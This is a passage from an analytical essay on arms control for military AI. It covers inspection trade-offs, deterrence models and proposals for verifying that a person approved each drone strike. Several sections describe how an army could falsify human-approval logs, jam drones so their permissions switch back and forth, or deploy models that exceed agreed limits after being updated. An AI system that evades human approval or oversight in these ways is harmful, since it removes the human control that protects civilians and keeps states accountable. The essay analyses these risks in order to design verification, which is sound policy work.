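δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

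Here S is what the two states save by having the deal, and so the most they can use to reward compliance. G is what a cheater gains if it succeeds in arming, and k is the cost of trying. λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ, slightly below 1, gives future benefits less weight than present ones. The left side is the reward the cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is its expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

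Inspections make cheating easier to detect and therefore less attractive. But they may also give the inspecting state such a military advantage that it would do better to break the deal and attack. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both states, so they make no deal.

In the model, everyone learns immediately when a state has successfully armed, which is a reasonable assumption for a battleship. But an army that stopped asking people to approve strikes could keep this secret. It might only need to change a software setting, so k would be close to zero and λ close to one. Success would no longer reveal the cheating, and the condition would become roughly τS ≥ G. When monitoring is poor, a limit on use could then survive only if breaking it gains very little. This is much more likely to be true of the promise about nuclear launch, which leaders have little wish to break, than of a limit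 on drones near the front.

Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for similar reasons, but limits on battleships didn't require inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the ships' construction.

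The trade-off is harder for technologies that both civilians and armed forces use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who consider how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Wide use matters because an inspector will see more secrets if the same equipment does many jobs. A missile silo is fairly easy to recognise and stands apart from ordinary industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. AI is hard to inspect for both reasons, since the same model can serve military or civilian purposes and the computers that run it may also hold intelligence reports and customers' data.

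Daley argues that better monitoring technology can leave less room for agreement. Suppose a country discloses only the times when its chips are busy. With better analysis, a rival could combine those reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory would finish its next model. Fearing this, the country reports less. The rival then becomes less certain that the country is complying, and the agreement's opponents within the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first country's fear worse.

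Daley also points out that, whatever the technology, governments still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not settle the difference, because both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

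His main example is an agreement to declare large training runs, so applying his argument to limits on use extends it. The argument is probably stronger there, because records of use reveal what a country is doing with its AI as well as how much computing it can do. But the cycle isn't inevitable. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought inspections would reveal little. Daley suggests designing monitors to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and letting the inspected country check what the monitors collect. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

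### Did a person approve the strike?

Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every drone strike. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. People must be able to see what shaped the model's recommendation and reject it, difficult cases must go to someone more senior, and the model must be unable to carry out an attack by itself. To prove to another country that it had met these conditions, an army would need several records of each strike.

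| Record | How an army could falsify it | What it would reveal to an enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The images and data the operator saw | Substitute clearer images later | How well its sensors work, and what fools them |
| The model's version and recommendation | Record an approved model and run another | The software's strengths and mistakes |
| The operator's identity, decision and time of approval | Let software use the operator's password or key | Who makes decisions, and how quickly |
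| The command to fire and the drone's response | Have another computer send the command | Radio methods and response times |
| A count of all drones launched and lost | Leave some out | The size of the force and its losses |

The check might work as follows. An operator looks at a target and approves the strike with a personal electronic key. The control station records the decision, and the drone attacks. That night the army sends the other country a single digital fingerprint of all the day's records. Harack and colleagues point out that combining the records would hide how many drones were flying. After the war, the other country chooses some strikes, the army reveals the matching records, and a neutral computer or panel checks them.

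The victims' evidence is useful here too, because they know where and when a drone hit them and can ask for the record of that strike. If the army has none, it has either lost the record or left it out. It can't easily invent one later, because it handed over the day's fingerprint before it knew which strikes anyone would ask about.

A record that is false from the start is a harder problem. Harack and colleagues note that a separate automated system could send the signal to fire. The drone would receive exactly the same command as if a person had sent it. Inspectors could look for such a system at the control station, but the army could install it after they left. Many attack drones also destroy themselves and their logs when they hit the target, so inspectors would depend heavily on records kept at a base the army controls.

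Even an accurate log might not show whether an operator considered each recommendation. An operator who approves 400 recommendations in an hour has an average of nine seconds for each, yet the log might show 400 valid approvals. Inspectors could set a minimum review time, but the operator could let that time pass without looking at the screen. An interview with a former operator might reveal more than the electronic records.

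The army would also have good reasons to keep the records secret. Images that had fooled the software would show an enemy how to build better decoys, and some records might be evidence of war crimes. Waiting until after the war to release the records would reduce the military danger. Harack and colleagues think even checks made years later might deter some misuse, but other states might not trust a system that let an army wait so long. The records would also arrive too late for a country that needed to know within a day whether a strike had been an accident.

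Such a system could be quite useful inside one country, where a court or an army's own inspectors could see the records immediately. Two allies might also accept it. It seems very unlikely to convince two countries at war that a person approved each strike.

### Does every limit need verification?

Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University, and found that nearly 40 per cent had no means of checking compliance. In the others, oversight ranged from consultation between the parties, through states' reports on themselves, to checks by an independent body. States made 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

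The count doesn't show whether the agreements without oversight worked worse than the others. The gas ban mostly held between the great powers without inspectors. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which also had no inspectors, and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Gas is hard to use unnoticed, whereas a laboratory can make germs in secret for years. Politics matters too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book on why some rivals accept intrusive verification while others rely on very little. Part of the book's explanation is uncertainty about political change at home.

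States can therefore do without verification when a breach would be obvious or when nobody would gain much from one. The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches may last because breaking it would bring little gain. Insisting on inspections could make that promise harder to extend, since no nuclear power wants foreigners examining its command system. By contrast, a state could gain a lot by breaking a rule that people must approve drone strikes, and the breach would not be obvious.

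Negotiators can sometimes write a rule so that breaches are easier to see, as the Nyon powers did when they restricted their own submarines. They could do the same with limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. Before launching a weapon, an army could seal a record of its serial number, permitted area and hours. If someone later found the wreck outside that area, the serial number would identify the record to open, and the army would have to reveal only a location and a time. This would show whether the weapon had stayed within its limits, but not whether anyone had looked at the target.

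## How quickly could a state abandon a limit on AI use, and what would deter it?

An army that had promised to have a person approve each drone strike could probably drop the requirement within hours, because it would already have the drones and most of the software. In 1939 Germany changed what its submarines did by sending them new orders. A government that wanted to drop a limit on AI in the same way would have to consider how soon its enemy would notice and how the enemy could respond. Records that an army reveals only after a war come too late to stop it from gaining by cheating.

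### A setting, a permission or an order

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a weapon that can find, track and rank targets by itself but waits for an operator's signal before it attacks. They thought making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They wrote for a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, but supporters of such weapons could accept the point too.

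The self-steering drones that Russia and Ukraine already use come close to this description. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) said in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them might be operating within a few years.

An AI agent's role in a headquarters could change just as quickly. Suppose the agent drafts orders, and an officer reads and sends them. If someone gives the agent the officer's password, it can send the orders itself, even though nobody has altered the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that models change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. A system could therefore pass a test and later exceed a limit without any government deciding to break the limit.

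A weapon might also breach a limit because of something the enemy did. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the researcher Burak Oktenli describes a drone circling inside an area its commander has approved. Jamming cuts its radio link and confuses its sensors, so the software correctly reduces what the drone may do without an operator's approval. Then the link returns for a moment, and the software restores full permission. An enemy who jammed in short pulses could make the drone switch repeatedly between reduced and full permission. Oktenli proposes removing permissions at once and restoring them slowly, after the evidence has been good for some time or an operator has confirmed it.

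### What still takes time

A state can make a drone autonomous by flipping a switch, but that doesn't ensure the drone will work well. The state also has to test what the drone will mistake for a target. Gubrud and Altmann expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be difficult to hide on a large scale.

American policy shows what a careful army thinks it needs before it uses autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, governs autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version, which Scharre (2023) annotated, requires realistic tests and rigorous checks of hardware and software. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a 2020 paper, notes that the armed forces are supposed to work out training, doctrine and tactics at the same time. The directive also requires lawyers to review weapons, including modified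 ones.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a force of existing drones.

| What the army has to do | Time if it starts after the decision | Time if it has prepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a setting or an order | Minutes to hours | The same |
| Install new software on its drones | Days | Hours |
| Test them against jamming and decoys | Months | None |
| Train crews and write tactics | Weeks to months | Days |
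| Replace hardware that requires a person's approval | Months or more | Weeks, if it has the parts |

A government can do much of the slow work before it abandons a limit. Testing a drone that guides itself to a target a person has approved also tests much of the software used by a drone that needs no approval. In the 1920s, German engineers similarly learned to build submarines by designing them for other navies.

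A state can also skip slow reviews and testing. According to Breaking Defense, the US deputy defense secretary can waive most of the senior review of an autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since passed a section on notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how he would protect American troops and allies if the revision cut testing short.

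A state can therefore get crude results within hours of abandoning a limit, but reliable results take months unless its army has prepared. Crude results may be enough for a surprise attack, but they are less useful in a long war, as the American navy found with its faulty torpedoes.

### When does cheating pay?

Game theorists use repeated games to study rivals who face the same choice many times. A simple one shows how the speed of detection and the size of the punishment combine to deter cheating. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for any real limit on AI.

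Suppose a government that breaks a limit gains g in each of the L periods its rival takes to detect the breach. After that, it loses c in each period compared with complying. A discount factor d gives later periods less weight, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. If d is 0.95 a month, a benefit a year away is worth slightly more than half as much as one today. If d is 0.7, it is worth about 1 per cent as much, which might describe a government that expects to lose a war soon.

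Breaking the limit doesn't pay if the gains before detection are worth less than the losses after it:

g(1 + d + … + d^(L−1)) < c(d^L + d^(L+1) + …)

Adding up both series and multiplying by 1 − d gives g(1 − d^L) < c × d^L, which rearranges to

d^L > g/(g + c).

The table shows how soon the rival must detect the breach for this to hold.

| Monthly gain and later monthly loss | Patient government (d = 0.95) | Desperate government (d = 0.7) |
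| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss is five times the gain | Within about 35 months | Within about 5 months |
| They are equal | Within about 13 months | Within about 2 months |
| The gain is five times the loss | Within about 3.5 months | Within about 2 weeks |
| There is no loss | Never deterred | Never deterred |

Fairly slow inspections can deter a patient government if both sides have about the same at stake. Only the expectation of discovery within weeks would deter a desperate one. Opening sealed records after a three-year war would deter even a patient government only if its monthly losses from then on were more than five times its monthly gains from cheating.

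The bottom row fits the gas attacks in Ethiopia and China, which other governments knew about but did not punish. It also fits Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, blame a lack of political will for the failure to act on those violations. When c is zero, the condition becomes d^L > 1, which is impossible, so better detection wouldn't have helped. Self-interest alone can't sustain a limit when the victims can't retaliate and no other state will do so for them.

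The model assumes that cheating is always detected and that there are no false alarms. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, a government that kept the rule would still have about a one in five chance of being punished within a year. Harsher punishments deter more cheating but make every false alarm more harmful, and in 1940 both Britain and Germany drew conclusions from bombs that had fallen in the wrong place. The model also assumes that the victim will carry out the punishment even when doing so would also harm the victim.

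The model also leaves out stigma. A leader may dislike breaking a rule even if nobody finds out, or may expect his own officers to object, as Churchill did with gas. Either reaction lowers the gain from the start and could protect a limit even when c is small.

The most serious omission is a decisive first gain. A punishment that begins at once and never ends has a present value of 20c at d = 0.95, but only about 3.3c at d = 0.7. If the first day's cheating gains more than the punishment would take away, the threat can't deter it, however good the detection. A surprise attack that destroys the enemy's forces would also leave the enemy unable to punish anyone. Daley similarly argues that, in the race to build advanced AI, a country that expects a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring that would weaken that lead.

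### Should the United States sign nothing?

In May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. The paper draws two warnings from history. Japan left the naval treaties openly and built what it liked, leaving its former partners with navies organised around limits Japan no longer recognised. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks both failures came from rules that were hard to verify and easy to break, and that an AI treaty would be very hard to verify and very easy to break.

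Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese government would let its own companies ignore it. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, because the same model can do both permitted and forbidden work.

The Japanese example doesn't fit R Street's argument very well. Verification had little to do with Japan's exit, since Japan gave two years' notice and the remaining powers had an escalator clause ready. The treaties did shape those powers' ships, as R Street argues, but the American fleet was smaller than the treaties allowed, so Congress and the president influenced its size more than the treaties did. If anything, the episode shows the advantage of a limit that takes years to break. Many limits on AI use could be broken faster, which is a better argument for R Street's conclusion than the one it makes.

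The Soviet example is stronger, though R Street exaggerates when it writes that the countries keeping the treaty never saw the cheating coming. The United States publicly questioned Soviet compliance in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but the programme continued. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty to sign, because the United States thought it could do without them. It would therefore probably have had no such weapons even if the Soviet Union had refused to join the treaty.

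R Street also picked two agreements that failed. Gubrud and Altmann list several that states regularly respect even though they contain no compliance measures, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. One fair objection is that armies didn't much want those weapons, but it applies less to the gas ban, because Britain and Germany both prepared for gas warfare on a large scale.

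Dodge and Hochberg's claim about courts is somewhat persuasive for rules that bind companies, but less so for rules that bind armed forces, which no court is likely to supervise in wartime. Nor does the interwar record suggest that democracies reliably obey such rules. Britain planned in 1940 to use gas first, despite having promised not to, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

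R Street's main worry is that a treaty would slow American AI development, so its argument applies most to caps and controls over laboratories. It doesn't object to crisis channels or to building consensus on military AI. A promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would place no burden on American companies, and if China broke it, the United States would have given up only something it didn't want to do. But under a binding rule requiring human approval for every drone strike, a state could gain a lot by cheating, and others could be slow to detect it. R Street's advice looks sound for such a rule unless negotiators can reduce the gain or speed up detection.

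American senators disagree about negotiating limits on AI with China. Semafor quotes James Lankford, a Republican, who wanted talks "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that China will negotiate in good faith but still recommends a narrow dialogue, combined with as much pressure as possible through controls on chip exports.

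### Making cheating slower and less rewarding

Negotiators could agree in advance on how to respond to a breach. Daley suggests consequences that start small, such as extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. He also wants the parties to define a serious breach before one happens. Trade sanctions would give a country some way to act when it can't or won't retaliate in kind, so c would no longer be zero. A small first step also does less damage if the accusation is wrong. But sanctions hurt the country imposing them. The League left oil out of its sanctions on Italy, and in 1936 Britain kept quiet about an overweight Italian cruiser because it wanted better relations. A written list of responses makes it more embarrassing to do nothing, but governments have accepted that embarrassment before.

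Release clauses, like the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, let a victim stop complying once its enemy has broken the rule. They address part of R Street's worry, because the honest party doesn't stay bound by a rule its enemy ignores. But they can't undo what the cheater gained before detection, and a clause that ended a whole agreement after one disputed drone strike would be dangerous. The naval escalator clause was better designed, since it relaxed one limit and left the rest of the treaty in force. An AI agreement could similarly release the victim only from the rule its enemy had broken, so that a violation of the promise about drones wouldn't end the one about nuclear launch.

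Notice periods lose most of their value for limits on AI use. Two years' notice helped when a battleship took four years to build, but a government that can change its drones overnight can choose whether to give any useful notice.

Physical separation addresses the problem more directly by making breakout slow again. A country could keep the computers that analyse missile warnings unconnected to the ones that transmit launch orders, so that a person has to carry the decision from one to the other. To automate the launch, it would then have to build and test a connection, which takes engineers and time and gives foreign intelligence services something to find. For remotely operated weapons, Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the operator and commander each carry a physical key, without which the weapon won't work. Designers would need to plan for this early. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance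 by Design II* notes that software companies are already making choices about supervision and audit records that will affect how well lawyers can review these weapons later.

Keeping AI separate from nuclear weapons sacrifices little, because no sensible government wants to connect them anyway. On a drone, separation has the same drawback as any rule requiring human approval, since jamming can cut the operator off. An army could also keep a second stock of drones without the lock. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore ban the development and testing of fully autonomous weapons as well as their use, with an exception for some defences against missiles and shells. A state that cheated would then have untested weapons it couldn't trust. But the ban would be hard to enforce while armies can legally test drones that guide themselves over the last kilometre.

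These measures don't help much if a government mistakes an accident for breakout, but the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 might. There is better evidence for this channel than for their reported understanding on military AI in November, because the two governments described it in almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said in September that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he gave no start date for the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert.

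A channel's usefulness also depends on what governments send through it. Germany could have told Britain the truth about the *Athenia* but lied, so a warning with records an outsider can check would be much more useful than a bare denial. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, and if an American company's agent got into a Chinese military network, the White House might first hear of it from Beijing.
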